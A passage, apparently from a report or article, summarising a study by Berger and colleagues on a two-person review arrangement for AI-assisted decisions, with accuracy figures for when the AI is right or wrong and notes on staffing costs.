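| One person, who saw the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Second person, who decided independently | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice tended to keep their own answer, which hurt their accuracy when the AI was right and protected it when the AI was wrong. The independent second person agreed with the AI's wrong answer slightly more than half the time, probably because cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was 12 points less accurate than one person with advice and 17 points less accurate than one person alone. It produced better decisions overall only because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

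An institution might therefore choose this arrangement if it wants the most right answers, but not if it mainly needs protection from the AI's mistakes. The arrangement also leaves an error unchecked whenever the first person makes the same mistake as the AI. The second person had to decide 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task, so the extra staff time could be considerable. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to the most skilled staff. When one of the best performers was the second person, accuracy was 5.6 to 17 points higher than with AI advice, and the gain was largest when the first person was one of the weakest.
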